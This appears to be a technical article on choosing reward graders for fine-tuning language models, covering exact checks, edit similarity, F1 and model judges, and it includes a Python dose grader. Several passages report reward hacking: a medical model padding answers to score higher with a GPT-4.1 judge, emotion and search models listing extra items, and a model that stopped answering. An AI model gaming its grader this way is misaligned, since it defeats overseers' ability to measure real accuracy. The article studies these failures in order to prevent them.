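F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "Obama" gets 0.67 and "Michelle Obama" gets 0.50. F1, like a character-based score, therefore gives credit for another person's name.

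Jayadas and colleagues trained three models with each reward, using different random seeds. They then tested them on seven sets of questions, six of which came from datasets the models hadn't trained on. These are the average exact-match rates from the best checkpoint in the first 180 training steps:

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
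| Token F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Token F1 with minimum | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The untrained model scored 9.2 percent. With all three seeds, training on exact matches produced fewer exact matches than training on word overlap. This is evidence against the idea that customers should always reward what they want to measure.

The likely reason is that exact matches were rare at first, making up about 4.6 percent of the models' answers during the first ten steps. If every question were equally hard, all five answers in a group would be wrong about 79 percent of the time (0.954⁵), and the exact reward would give those groups no signal. Jayadas and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't record how much the rewards varied within groups. They note that larger groups might help. By the same calculation, all the answers in a group of 16 would be wrong only about 47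 percent of the time.

On the questions that needed several facts, the exact-match models failed to finish 22.8 percent of their attempts, compared with 12.7 percent for token F1 and 5.0 percent for token F1 with the minimum. All three types did best when they finished after two searches. In those cases the exact-match models were right most often, at 38.6 percent against 37.8 and 34.1 percent. So the exact reward didn't make the finished answers worse, but it also didn't favor a wrong answer over an unfinished search, since both earned zero.

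A small reward for finishing might correct this without rewarding answers that name the wrong person. Jayadas and colleagues didn't test an exact-match reward with the 0.1 minimum, so it's unclear from their experiment how much of the benefit came from word overlap.

The ranking is also uncertain. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would come last with all three seeds 3.7 percent of the time, and one of the three would do so 11 percent of the time. Jayadas and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the same questions on which they reported results, which inflates all the scores. With seed 44, the exact-match model caught up later and reached 31.8 percent after about 310 steps, slightly ahead of token F1 with the minimum, so exact rewards may just start more slowly.

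Other search experiments have had mixed results with word-overlap rewards. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that F1 worked better than exact matching for a larger model. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that a plain F1 reward made a model stop giving answers, because a missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one. Deducting 0.1 for failing to search and another 0.1 for failing to answer made training more stable. Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse under their own plain F1 reward and did not determine what triggers it.

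The training logs also show why reward is a poor way to compare graders. With seed 44, token F1 with the minimum had the highest average reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5 percent. Its reward was higher partly because well-formed wrong answers earned 0.1.

### Three graders for medical answers

OpenAI's medical guide describes the effect of changing graders on a real RFT service. o4-mini was trained on 100 patient cases and tested on another 100.

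The reward stagnated with the first, the string grader that mixes 0.85 `token_set_ratio` with 0.15 exact match. OpenAI attributes this to a signal that "wasn't rich enough", probably because word overlap had too little to do with medical correctness. Ties between answers probably weren't the main problem, since the grader could produce many different scores. The reference answers also had no common template, so the model couldn't raise its score across the dataset by learning one phrasing, as it could with the invoice totals.

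For the second run, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as a judge. Its instructions awarded points that could add up:

| What the judge looked for | Points |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same words | +0.15 |
| A clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| The same family of diseases | +0.35 |
| Some shared terms | +0.15 |
| Nothing in common | −0.10 |

Scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers hadn't become more accurate. The model had started to pad them with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, even though the prompt asked for exactly one phrase. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model's answer began "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin".

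This padding worked on a language model grader, so it doesn't show that every string grader has the same weakness. Levenshtein similarity would give that answer at most 0.15 because almost all of its characters are extra, while `token_set_ratio` would give it 1.00 because it contains the reference. The guide's first grader would therefore have given the same trick 0.85, although OpenAI doesn't report any padding in that run.

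The third grader was another GPT-4.1 judge with more detailed instructions. Levenshtein similarity makes up a tenth of its score, and medical closeness, rated on a six-level scale, makes up the rest. Its worked examples misstate Levenshtein similarities.

Other examples in the instructions contain mistakes that could matter more. One gives "riboflavin deficiency" a score of 0.825 against "riboflavin" and calls the extra word a benign difference, although a vitamin deficiency is not a vitamin. Another omits the 0.05 penalty that the instructions require when an answer leaves out "acute".

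Training with this grader raised the model's score on the test cases, averaged over three rounds of answers, from 0.667 to 0.719. The larger o3 model averaged 0.678 without fine-tuning, but its three rounds ranged from 0.649 to 0.714, a wider spread than the gain from training. The fine-tuned model also used 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer, up from 424 before training. OpenAI measured the improvement with the same grader that supplied the reward, and used o3 instead of medical experts to spot-check that grader.

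Some answers were still too long. One gave the right disease, acute rheumatic fever, but also included its cause and the type of immune reaction.

OpenAI prints a score of exactly 0.85 for that answer and attributes it to the third grader, but the printed scores almost certainly come from the old string grader. That grader gives 0.85 when an answer contains the reference and adds other words. The score of 0.5525 for "carotid duplex ultrasound" against "carotid doppler" also fits its formula, since their `token_set_ratio` is 0.65 and 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.5525. Several of the printed scores have about 16 decimal places, even though the third grader's instructions require three.

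In the guide, OpenAI also counts how many answers fall into each range of scores and treats a shift towards the middle as evidence of "stronger medical reasoning". If those counts come from the string grader too, as they appear to, they measure shared words rather than reasoning. They also help show whether answers became more exact, because the string grader gives more than 0.85 only to an exact match. The highest range contained 24 answers before training and 20 afterwards. A drop of four answers in 100 could be chance, but these counts don't show that the model became more exact.

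### Padding without a judge model

A model can also learn to exploit a fixed scoring rule that ignores extra words. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward compared the model's words with human labels, using charts that group related emotions. Synonyms within an answer didn't affect the score, but each new kind of emotion gave the model another chance to match a label, and it began to produce long lists.

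Lian and colleagues stopped this padding by multiplying the reward by a length penalty. In one version, when the answer has more emotion words than the reference, the penalty is the number in the reference divided by the number in the answer. If the reference has two words and the answer has six, the model keeps a third of its reward. This penalty lowered the test score slightly, from 68.39 to 67.79, but the long lists had partly inflated the score without a penalty. A stricter penalty also stopped the padding, but made the reward deteriorate during training.

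*R1-Searcher* found a similar problem when it rewarded any answer that contained the reference. The model often padded the correct answer with a lot of unnecessary information. `partial_ratio` and `token_set_ratio` are lenient in a similar way, so they carry a higher risk of padding than plain edit distance.

### The missing test: wrong digits

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model with an edit-distance reward and then counted its wrong digits, dates or fields. The prediction that such a reward produces near misses in factual answers is therefore based on the formulas and on indirect evidence, such as the results for the taught Qwen3-1.7B.

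Several projects have used edit distance for transcription, where the model copies text from a page or image. *Infinity Parser* (2025) combines it with rewards for layout and reading order. *POCA* (2026), which trains models to draw legible text in images, uses it because a check on whole sentences gave too many scores of zero. *DocPO* (2026) modifies the reward to widen the score gaps between the best answers in a group. That could push the model harder toward exact answers, but a wider gap doesn't show whether the model makes fewer mistakes when copying numbers.

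Errors of this kind occur in document-reading systems. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports that one system changed a museum's conversion rate from 26 to 20 percent, and that in another case an extra digit made a software timeout ten times longer. But the paper benchmarks finished systems and doesn't trace these errors to the rewards used in training.

The closest experiments on data extraction score each part of the output separately. *Extract-0* (2025) averages the scores for individual fields and has special rules for numbers and dates. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) trains a document reader with 34 reward terms, including terms for table cells and chart values. Both designs are sensible, but they can't show what would have happened with a single edit-distance score.

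A researcher could run the missing experiment by training the same model twice on the same invoices, once with a similarity reward and once with a normalized exact check, and counting the wrong amounts on new invoices. It needn't be expensive, since Jayadas and colleagues put the rented computing for each of their full-length runs at about $120 to $140.

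## Choosing between a similarity score and an exact check

Until someone runs that experiment, a customer has to choose a grader from the nature of the task. Four questions settle most cases.

### Questions about the task

The choice depends on whether changing one character changes the meaning of the answer. A customer can test this by altering a random character in each of a few reference answers. Almost any altered digit in "$1,250,000" gives a different total, so the reward should come from an exact check. In a page of prose, most alterations produce a typo that a reader would barely notice, so a similarity score can work.

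An exact check is suitable when a program can list the valid forms of an answer or convert them to one form. A program can convert amounts and dates, and it can often list names. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a blog post about extracting facts from military press releases, describes a dataset in which the Afghan province of Paktia appears as "paktya" in 197 of 4,822 entries, so a strict comparison would reject a right answer. The post solves this with a short table that maps "paktya" to "paktia". A similarity grader would be a poor substitute, because "paktika", a different province, has a higher Indel ratio against "paktia" (0.92) than "paktya" does (0.83).

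How often does the starting model already succeed? An exact check teaches the model something only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model is right with probability p and the service samples G answers, the chance of such a group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per prompt, the chance that at least one is correct is 8 percent if the model's success rate is 1 percent, 34 percent if it is 5 percent, and 57 percent if it is 10 percent. These figures assume that all prompts are equally hard, which is not true in practice, but they suggest that an exact check is workable from a success rate of about 10 percent. Below that, a customer can sample more answers per prompt or start with supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. Such fine-tuning made a pass/fail reward feasible for several of Clay and colleagues' models.

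Another option is to remove prompts the model learns nothing from. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), a report on a document-reading model, describes dropping training samples with very high or very low rewards. Rangapur and colleagues tried removing pages on which all eight of the model's samples scored alike. Training without those pages gave better results at both points they measured, but the advantage was smaller at the second, and they ultimately kept the pages.

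An exact check suits short outputs, while a similarity score suits long text in which small slips are small faults. If a model gets 99.9 percent of characters right and its errors are independent, it will copy a ten-character amount perfectly about 99 percent of the time, but a 2,000-character page only about 14 percent of the time. An exact check on the whole page would therefore reject most of the model's transcriptions, even though they are very good.

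Here is how the answers work out for eight common kinds of output:

| Output | Does one character matter? | Can a program compare the valid forms? | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | Yes | Yes, as a number and a currency | Exact check on both |
| Doses | Yes | Yes, in a common unit | Exact check on drug, number and unit together |
| Identifiers | Yes | Usually only one form is valid | Exact check |
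| Dates | Yes | Yes, as year, month and day | Exact check |
| Personal names | Often | Yes, if the dataset lists the people and their aliases | Exact check against the list, or a model grader if there is no list |
| Free-text diagnoses | Often | Only with a good list of synonyms | Synonym list first, then a model grader |
| Transcriptions | Rarely in prose, nearly always in numbers | Mostly, since the page fixes the text | Edit similarity for prose, separate checks for numbers, tables and formulas |
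| Code patches | Yes | No, but a program can run the patch | The project's tests, or similarity if the tests won't run |

Code patches are the one case where the best check takes a lot of computing. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model as a coding agent on 4,500 software tasks, with a reward of 1 if a patch passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. In 200 training steps, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42 percent. The run took six days on 64 H100 processors. Each step started 512 isolated copies of software projects at once, and the load from parallel experiments kept crashing the system until the team changed how it scheduled the copies. The result isn't comparable with SWE-RL's 34.8 percent because the models and working methods differ, but it shows that a model can learn to repair software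 from a strict pass/fail reward. At the starting success rate of 23 percent, about 88 percent of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong patches.

### Transcription, the best case for edit distance

When the task is to copy a page, the number of wrong characters is close to what the customer cares about. On a page of 3,000 characters, five wrong letters give a similarity of 0.998 and fifty give 0.983, which correctly ranks the first copy as better.

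*Infinity Parser* tested this on document parsing, which means turning an image of a page into text that keeps its headings, tables and reading order. Its reward added three scores: the Levenshtein similarity of matching paragraphs, a score for producing the right number of paragraphs, and a score for putting them in the right order. The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read images, and each training method used 43,000 documents. The table gives the average edit distance from the reference as a share of length, so lower is better:

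| Training | English pages | Chinese pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.198 | 0.261 |
| Edit similarity alone | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| Edit similarity and paragraph count | 0.159 | 0.200 |
| All three scores | 0.141 | 0.197 |

Edit similarity alone beat supervised fine-tuning, and adding the two structural scores improved the result further. Some improvement was expected because the test measured much the same thing as the reward. Stronger evidence comes from olmOCR-Bench, a set of about 7,000 pass/fail tests on 1,400 pages, where the trained model scored 82.5 and the original model scored 65.5.

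The Allen Institute for AI, which produced that benchmark, trained its model with exact checks instead of a similarity score. In *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), the reward comes from unit tests, small programs that each check one property of the output. A test might check that a phrase appears, that a page number doesn't, or that one table cell is to the right of another.

Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026), in *The OLMOCR Project*, raise two objections to edit distance. First, a page can have several correct transcriptions. A caption may reasonably come before or after the passage it interrupts, but edit distance penalizes whichever order the reference doesn't use. Second, edit distance can be a poor measure of how serious an error is. In their example, one output for a table styles the header cells differently in the code but looks identical on the page, while another moves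 a score into the wrong column. The harmless output has an edit distance of 32.08 and the wrong one 3.70.

The olmOCR 2 reward still gives partial credit because it is the share of a page's tests that the output passes, so four out of six earns 0.67. Pages average about 14 tests each, which would take far too long to write by hand. Instead, a language model recreated real pages as HTML, and a program could use that code to generate both a page image and its tests. This cost about $0.12 per page, or roughly $260 for all 2,186 pages. Mistakes in copying the original page don't matter because the OCR model trains on an image of the recreated one.

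The score on olmOCR-Bench rose from 78.5 to 82.4, but that gain includes the effects of new training data and of averaging six trained models. Poznanski and colleagues (2026) attribute 5.3 points to reinforcement learning, mostly from formulas and tables. Reinforcement learning added little on old scans, where the main difficulty is recognizing the letters.

Infinity-Parser and olmOCR 2 scored about the same on the benchmark, at 82.5 and 82.4, with a margin of error of about one point. Both are 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen family. The tie slightly favours Infinity-Parser's edit-distance reward, because olmOCR 2 trained on the same kinds of tests that the benchmark uses. Infinity-Parser did better on long passages of small print (86.4 against 81.9), and olmOCR 2 did better at leaving out headers and footers (96.1 against 88.7). An earlier olmOCR model already scored 95.1 on headers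 and footers without reinforcement learning, so the reward doesn't explain that lead. The two teams also used different training data, and Poznanski and colleagues leave a direct comparison of the rewards to future work.

Later systems mostly choose a measure for each type of content. MinerU2.5-Pro, *TeleOCR* (2026) and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) all use edit similarity for text. For tables they use a tree edit distance, which compares the structure of rows and cells, and for formulas they use a measure that compares rendered symbols. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies separate measures by noting that a table can contain mostly correct text in the wrong cells, and a formula can look similar as a string but mean something else.

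Even Infinity-Parser's successor has moved in this direction. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) keeps edit similarity for full-page text but uses other measures for tables, formulas and item positions. Edit distance is a bad measure of position because it compares coordinates digit by digit. Moving a box from 199 to 200 changes all three digits, while moving it from 100 to 900 changes only one. The new model scores 87.6 on olmOCR-Bench, but this can't be credited to the new rewards alone because the model is also much larger than its predecessor and was trained on far more data.

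*LightOnOCR* (2026) extends the olmOCR unit tests, and *TexOCR* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to converting pages into LaTeX, the typesetting code that many scientists use. Training on the share of tests passed raised TexOCR's overall score from 70.0 to 75.0. The share of valid references to figures and tables rose from 74.1 to 86.8 percent, but the share of documents that compiled rose only from 44.3 to 45.2 percent. One missing brace can stop a whole document from compiling, yet that failure lowers a share-of-tests reward no more than any other failed test.

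Rangapur and colleagues criticize both approaches. A whole-page edit distance doesn't show which cell of a table is wrong, while a single pass/fail test gives a nearly correct table the same score as a missing one. They trained their OCRia-1 model with graded scores where a partly correct answer is useful and pass/fail checks elsewhere, such as whether a page that should contain a table has a readable one. OCRia-1 scores higher than the other systems they tested on four benchmarks, although they attribute this more to its training data than to its rewards.

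A sensible reward for a customer's ordinary business documents would combine edit similarity for the running text with exact checks on the numbers, because one wrong digit lowers the similarity of a 3,000-character page by only 0.0003.

### Steeper scores and thresholds

Customers who want partial credit on a task with exact answers can limit the harm in several ways. They can write most of these into a combined grader's formula, which in OpenAI's and Microsoft's services can also include powers and the `floor` function. Suppose `sim` is an Indel ratio and `exact` is a check that returns 1 when two amounts are numerically equal. The last two columns show the same error in references of different lengths.

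| Formula | Right, same string | Right, but with ".00" added | One wrong digit in 10 characters | One wrong digit in 50 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sim` | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| `sim ^ 20` | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| `floor(sim)` | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| `(sim + exact) / 2` | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| `max(exact, 0.1 * sim)` | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| `exact * (0.9 + 0.1 * sim)` | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

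Raising similarity to the 20th power heavily penalizes a single wrong character only when the reference is short. It cuts the score of a wrong contract total from 0.90 to 0.12, but one wrong character in n gives (1 − 1/n)^20, which approaches 1 as the reference gets longer. At 200 characters, the wrong answer still earns 0.90. In the earlier invoice example, where three answers were full sentences and one was a bare amount, the two answers with wrong totals would still get positive advantages of about +0.22, and the correct bare amount would get −1.60.

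A Python grader could make the power grow with the length of the reference. With a power of 2n, an answer with one wrong character earns between 0.12 and 0.14 at any of these lengths. That fixes the length problem but not the order of the scores, because raising scores to a positive power doesn't change their ranking. The correct total with ".00" added still scores below the wrong total.

Steepening the score makes more sense when the ranking is already good and the scores have bunched together near the top. *DocPO* does this for document parsing by raising the similarity to a power that grows from 1 towards 9 during training. The reward is proportional to similarity at first, and differences between high scores are magnified later. On one benchmark, the edit distance for text was 0.0358 before reinforcement learning, 0.0238 after training on plain similarity and 0.0125 with the rising power.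 But even at a power of 9, a similarity of 0.98 earns a reward of 0.83, so the method is suited to improving transcriptions but not to rejecting wrong totals.

The `floor` function rounds down, so `floor(sim)` gives 1 only for a perfect similarity score. This tests for an exact match after any cleaning the similarity function does, so an answer with a lost minus sign or a reversed route can still pass. Adding a constant lowers the cut-off, so `floor(sim + 0.1)` gives 1 to any answer scoring at least 0.9, including the contract total that is wrong by $100,000.

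### Caps and early phases

An average such as `(sim + exact) / 2` gives wrong answers less than half marks, but the weights can misrepresent how much each part influences training. In OpenAI's name-and-email example, once the model always copies the email correctly, that half of the reward is constant and only name similarity affects the advantages. Rangapur and colleagues saw a related problem in one training run, where the text-formatting score became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps and the model got worse at tables.

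A cap is safer. `max(exact, 0.1 * sim)` gives every right answer 1, whatever its format, and no wrong answer more than 0.1. The size of the cap matters. Suppose a group of G answers contains a right one, no reward is negative, and a wrong answer earns c. The group's mean is then at least (1 + c)/G, so the wrong answer can't score above average if

c ≤ 1 / (G − 1)

The limit is 0.14 for groups of eight and 0.07 for groups of sixteen. If a customer keeps the cap below the limit, no wrong answer will gain in any group that also contains a right one. The plain average gives a near miss 0.45, far above both limits.

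The cap does nothing when all the answers to a prompt are wrong, because their rewards are all `0.1 * sim` and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1. Methods that skip this division do shrink the effect of similarity to a tenth. Early in training, the customer wants the model to learn from near misses. Later, this becomes a problem on the hardest prompts, where the model keeps learning from them and may never find the right answer.

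That is the reason to use similarity only early in training and then switch to an exact check. A combined grader's formula takes the graders' scores as input but not the training step, so it can't make the switch. The customer needs a custom training loop or, if the service allows it, a second job that starts from the first job's model. The customer should switch once enough groups contain a right answer, which with eight samples per group means a success rate of around 10 percent. That rate should be measured with the exact check, since average similarity can rise even when the success rate doesn't.

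DocPO's rising power applies the same idea gradually, but it never removes the credit for near misses. For amounts and dates, switching abruptly to an exact check is probably better. Supervised fine-tuning may be an even better first phase, because it shows the model the right answer directly.

### Correctness as a multiplier

Multiplying another score by an exact check gives every wrong answer zero, however closely it resembles the reference. The other score can then rank the right answers. In the last row of the table, similarity accounts for at most a tenth of the reward, so a right total in an unusual format loses only a little. However, a group with only wrong answers gives no training signal, just as with a plain exact check.

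The same structure works for an answer with an explanation. The reward `verdict * (0.7 + 0.3 * explanation)` gives 0.70 to a right verdict with a useless explanation and 0 to a wrong verdict with a persuasive one. Averaging the two scores would give the wrong verdict 0.50.

DocPO multiplies its reward for formulas by a compilation check, so LaTeX code that fails to compile earns zero. If the code compiles, a judge model's yes-or-no verdict on whether the formula means the same thing is worth 0.8, and edit similarity is worth 0.2. Removing the compilation check lowered the formula score from 93.93 to 92.93 on one benchmark and from 87.69 to 86.61 on a harder one. Edit similarity alone lowered the score on the harder benchmark from 86.69 to 85.89.

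Rangapur and colleagues use a multiplier to reduce the reward for transcriptions that are too short. They found that subtracting a penalty could give an empty output a higher reward than one containing half the page. A multiplier avoids this because an output with no correct content starts with zero credit and stays at zero when multiplied.

Multiplying a similarity score by an exact check only blocks credit for errors that the exact check can detect. If the customer changes the name-and-email formula to `name * email`, an answer with the wrong email scores 0, but "John Roe" with the right email still scores 0.875, so the name needs its own check.

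### Credit for correct parts

Many tasks ask for several facts, and each correct one is evidence of real progress. The simplest reward is the share of fields that match exactly. In one of the press-release examples in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task*, the model gets the province, event type and number captured right but the target group and number killed wrong, so it earns 0.6. If the program can't parse the output, the reward is zero.

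The customer has to decide what counts as a part. A correct invoice date is useful even if the total is wrong, but the number in a dose is no use with the wrong unit. Parts that are useful separately should be added, and parts that only make sense together should be multiplied. For a prescription, that could be

`(date + drug * number * unit) / 2`

If the model writes "5 mcg" instead of "5 mg" and gets everything else right, this reward gives 0.50, all of it for the date. Averaging the four checks would give 0.75. The digits of a total don't count as separate parts, because a total with six of its seven digits correct is still unusable.

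Empty fields can earn credit they shouldn't. Rangapur and colleagues tested their reward terms on made-up outputs before training and found that an empty answer earned a quarter of the total reward. Some terms returned a middling score when there was nothing to compare, so the team changed those terms to return zero. They also found that a check on order has to require some content, because an empty list always passes.

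### When a model grader is worth its cost

A model grader is the better choice when whether an answer is right depends on its meaning, no list covers the valid wordings, and no program can test the result. This is often true of free-text diagnoses, explanations and summaries. A few lines of code will compare amounts and dates more reliably than a model grader.

The cost of a model judge depends on how many answers it grades. If a job goes through 1,000 prompts three times and samples eight answers each time, the judge grades 24,000 answers. That costs $240 at one cent per answer, or $2,400 at ten cents, which is possible with a reasoning model and long documents. Microsoft's service pauses a job when training and grading together reach $5,000, so an expensive judge can use up much of that allowance.

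Numeric scores from a judge also add noise. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge gives three of them 0.90 and the other 0.85. GRPO turns that meaningless difference into an advantage of −1.73 for the lower-scored answer. A judge that chooses between "right" and "wrong" will usually be more consistent than one that picks a number between 0 and 1, although its verdicts can still vary on borderline cases.

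OpenAI advises customers to have experts rank some answers before training and check that the judge's scores put them in the same order. The answers should include long, padded ones, since the judge scored padded answers too highly in OpenAI's own medical example.

`max(exact, judge)` gives full marks to any answer that matches the reference or a listed synonym, even if the judge wrongly scores it lower. A custom training loop can also call the judge only when the output is readable and the exact check has failed. If a synonym list settles 60 percent of the answers, the $2,400 bill falls to $960.

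## Writing normalized exact checks

A normalized exact check converts the model's answer and the reference to one standard form before comparing them. For the contract total, the standard form could be a number and a currency code. "$1.25 million" and "$1,250,000.00" both become 1250000 and USD, so they receive a reward of 1. "$1,350,000" becomes 1350000 and receives 0.

### From the model's output to a score

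The procedure has six steps:

1. Make the model return its answer in a fixed field.
2. Read that field and nothing else.
3. Convert the field and the reference to the standard form, using the same function for both.
4. Compare them with a rule that suits the type of value.
5. Return 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
6. Return 0 for output the program can't read, and keep a separate count of these cases.

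For the first step, OpenAI's and Microsoft's services let the customer supply a JSON schema, which describes the fields the output must contain. Microsoft's example requires one field and forbids any others. In a dose task, the model might return `{"dose": "0.5 mg"}`. The schema is easy to forget, but OpenAI passes the parsed fields to a grader only if the job includes one. Without it, a grader that checks the `dose` field receives no value and scores every answer 0.

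Careless reading of the output lets many wrong answers through. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checkers and repaired them one step at a time. A checker for arithmetic that took the first number anywhere in the reply accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23 percent, and comparing the numbers strictly cut it to zero. A checker for JSON calls to software tools needed more repairs:

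| What the checker requires, added one at a time | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|
| The required fields are present | 87% |
| The tool name is right | 75% |
| The values are right | 37% |
| There are no extra fields | 25% |
| No field appears twice | 12% |
| There is nothing outside the JSON object | 0% |

Ray designed the test cases to trigger these faults, so the percentages don't predict how often a model would produce such outputs. But some of the faults are easy to overlook. For example, Python's JSON reader accepts `{"dose": "5 mg", "dose": "0.5 mg"}` without an error and keeps only the last value, so a model could give two answers and get credit for one.

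The reference needs the same conversion as the answer, and this conversion can also fail. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a reference directly can alter the mathematical expression. If the program can't read a reference, no answer to that prompt can earn a reward. The customer should convert every reference before training and have someone look at the failures.

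Unreadable values can also cause false positives. If the conversion function returns an empty value for anything it can't read, an unreadable answer will match an unreadable reference and get full marks. The grader has to check for empty values before it compares the two.

Microsoft warns that a training job fails if its grader raises too many exceptions, so the code should catch errors and always return a number. An error scored as 0 looks like a wrong answer, so errors should also be counted separately. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four configurations of mathematics checkers on rewritten versions of correct answers. One returned a verdict on only 87.3 percent of the inputs but accepted every rewritten answer it could parse, so it needed a better parser rather than a different comparison rule.

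### Amounts and measurements

The standard form of an amount is a signed number with a currency. Thousands separators are a problem because conventions differ between countries. "1.250" usually means 1,250 in German and 1.25 in English. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "3,14" among the right answers that a checker can wrongly reject when the reference is "3.14". A program that deletes commas would read that answer as 314.

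The easiest solution is to define the amount as a JSON number, which can't contain thousands separators and always uses a point for decimals. The currency can go in a second field with a fixed list of codes, because "$" could mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars. If the amounts must stay as text, the program should follow the source document's number format rather than guess the format from each answer. It also needs to recognize negative numbers written in different ways, such as "(3.5)", "3.5-" and with the typographic minus sign "−", which Python can't read as part of a number.

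Checking an amount copied from a document requires no tolerance. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the reference. When the reference was below 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every such answer that it could parse. For the contract total, the tolerance would be $125.

A check on measurements should convert both values to a base unit, such as grams or metres, and compare them within a stated tolerance. If the reference is 30.5 cm and the model answers 12 inches, the answer converts to 30.48 cm, which differs from the reference only by rounding. A sensible tolerance is half a unit in the last digit of the reference, which here accepts anything from 30.45 to 30.55 cm.

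How much rounding to allow depends on the task. Xu and colleagues accept "1.3%" when the reference is "1.27%". That may be fine for a school problem, but on a loan of $1,250,000 the difference in interest is $375 a year. They also accept "18.8" for "18.8°". This is reasonable if the question asks for degrees, but a dose without a unit is useless unless the schema fixes the unit. Capitalization also matters in units, because mW is a milliwatt and MW is a megawatt, which is a billion times larger.

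### Dates, identifiers, names and lists

Dates should be in ISO 8601 format (year-month-day). The main problem is ambiguous dates like 03/04/2024, which is March 4 in the United States and April 3 in most other countries. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 132 become a different valid date when the day and month are swapped, so a grader that accepts either reading gives credit for many wrong dates. Some date parsers read the first number as the month unless it is over 12, so they would read 12/04/2024 as December 4 and 13/04/2024 as April 13, even if both come from the same document.

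It's safer to reject dates with slashes and accept only the ISO form, and perhaps dates that spell out the month. Parsers can also fill in missing parts of a date. If a parser turns "March 2024" into March 1, 2024, an incomplete answer matches a reference of 2024-03-01.

Identifiers, such as invoice and account numbers, are text even when they consist only of digits. Treating them as numbers turns "00123" into 123, which may belong to another customer. Spreadsheet software often does this when someone prepares the reference data, so the error can be in the dataset before the grader runs. Identifiers also need an exact comparison, because the checker with the 0.01 percent tolerance would accept invoice 10483 in place of 10482. The program can remove spaces and hyphens if they only aid readability, as in bank account numbers printed in groups of four.

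For names, the grader should use a table that maps each accepted spelling to one entry, or an identifier if the dataset has one, but never a similarity cut-off. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* combines its table of spellings with a check that the answer is one of Afghanistan's 34 provinces. The list of provinces comes from an outside source because the dataset's own column contained misspellings, regions such as "southern afghanistan" and cells with several values. A table of people should also leave out ambiguous spellings, such as "J. Doe" when it could mean John or Jane.

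Lists should usually be compared as sets, so that order doesn't matter. The two sets have to be equal, because if the grader only checks that the reference items appear in the answer, a model can earn full marks by listing everything in the document. Sets also ignore repetition, so two payments of $500 look the same as one. If repetition matters, the grader can sort both lists and compare them item by item. If order matters, as in the stops on a route, it should compare the lists without sorting them. The model should return a JSON array, because splitting text at commas breaks "Doe, John" into two names.

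### A grader for doses

This Python grader compares doses by weight. It uses only Python's standard library, so it runs on OpenAI's and Microsoft's services without extra packages.

```python
import re
from decimal import Decimal

MCG_PER_UNIT = {
    "mcg": 1,
    "\u00b5g": 1,      # micro sign
    "\u03bcg": 1,      # Greek letter mu
    "mg": 1000,
    "g": 1000000,
}
DOSE = re.compile(r"([0-9]{1,9}(?:\.[0-9]{1,9})?) ?(\S+)")

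def to_mcg(text):
    if not isinstance(text, str):
        return None
    match = DOSE.fullmatch(text.strip())
    if match is None or match.group(2) not in MCG_PER_UNIT:
        return None
    return Decimal(match.group(1)) * MCG_PER_UNIT[match.group(2)]

def grade(sample, item):
    output = sample.get("output_json")
    if not isinstance(output, dict):
        return 0.0
    answer = to_mcg(output.get("dose"))
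    reference = to_mcg(item.get("reference_dose"))
    if answer is None or reference is None:
        return 0.0
    return 1.0 if answer == reference else 0.0
```

The function `to_mcg` expects one number and one unit, looks the unit up in the table and converts the dose to micrograms. It returns `None` for anything else. `Decimal` stores decimal fractions exactly, unlike ordinary floating-point numbers. The table has two entries for "µg" because the micro sign and the Greek letter mu look alike but are different characters.

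Here is what happens to four answers when the reference is "0.5 mg", which converts to 500 micrograms. The last column gives the Indel ratio for comparison:

| Answer | Calculation | Micrograms | Score | Indel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | 0.5 × 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 500 mcg | 500 × 1 | 500 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 mg | 5 × 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 500 mg | 500 × 1,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0.67 |

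The similarity score ranks both overdoses above the correct "500 mcg", including the one that is a thousand times too large.

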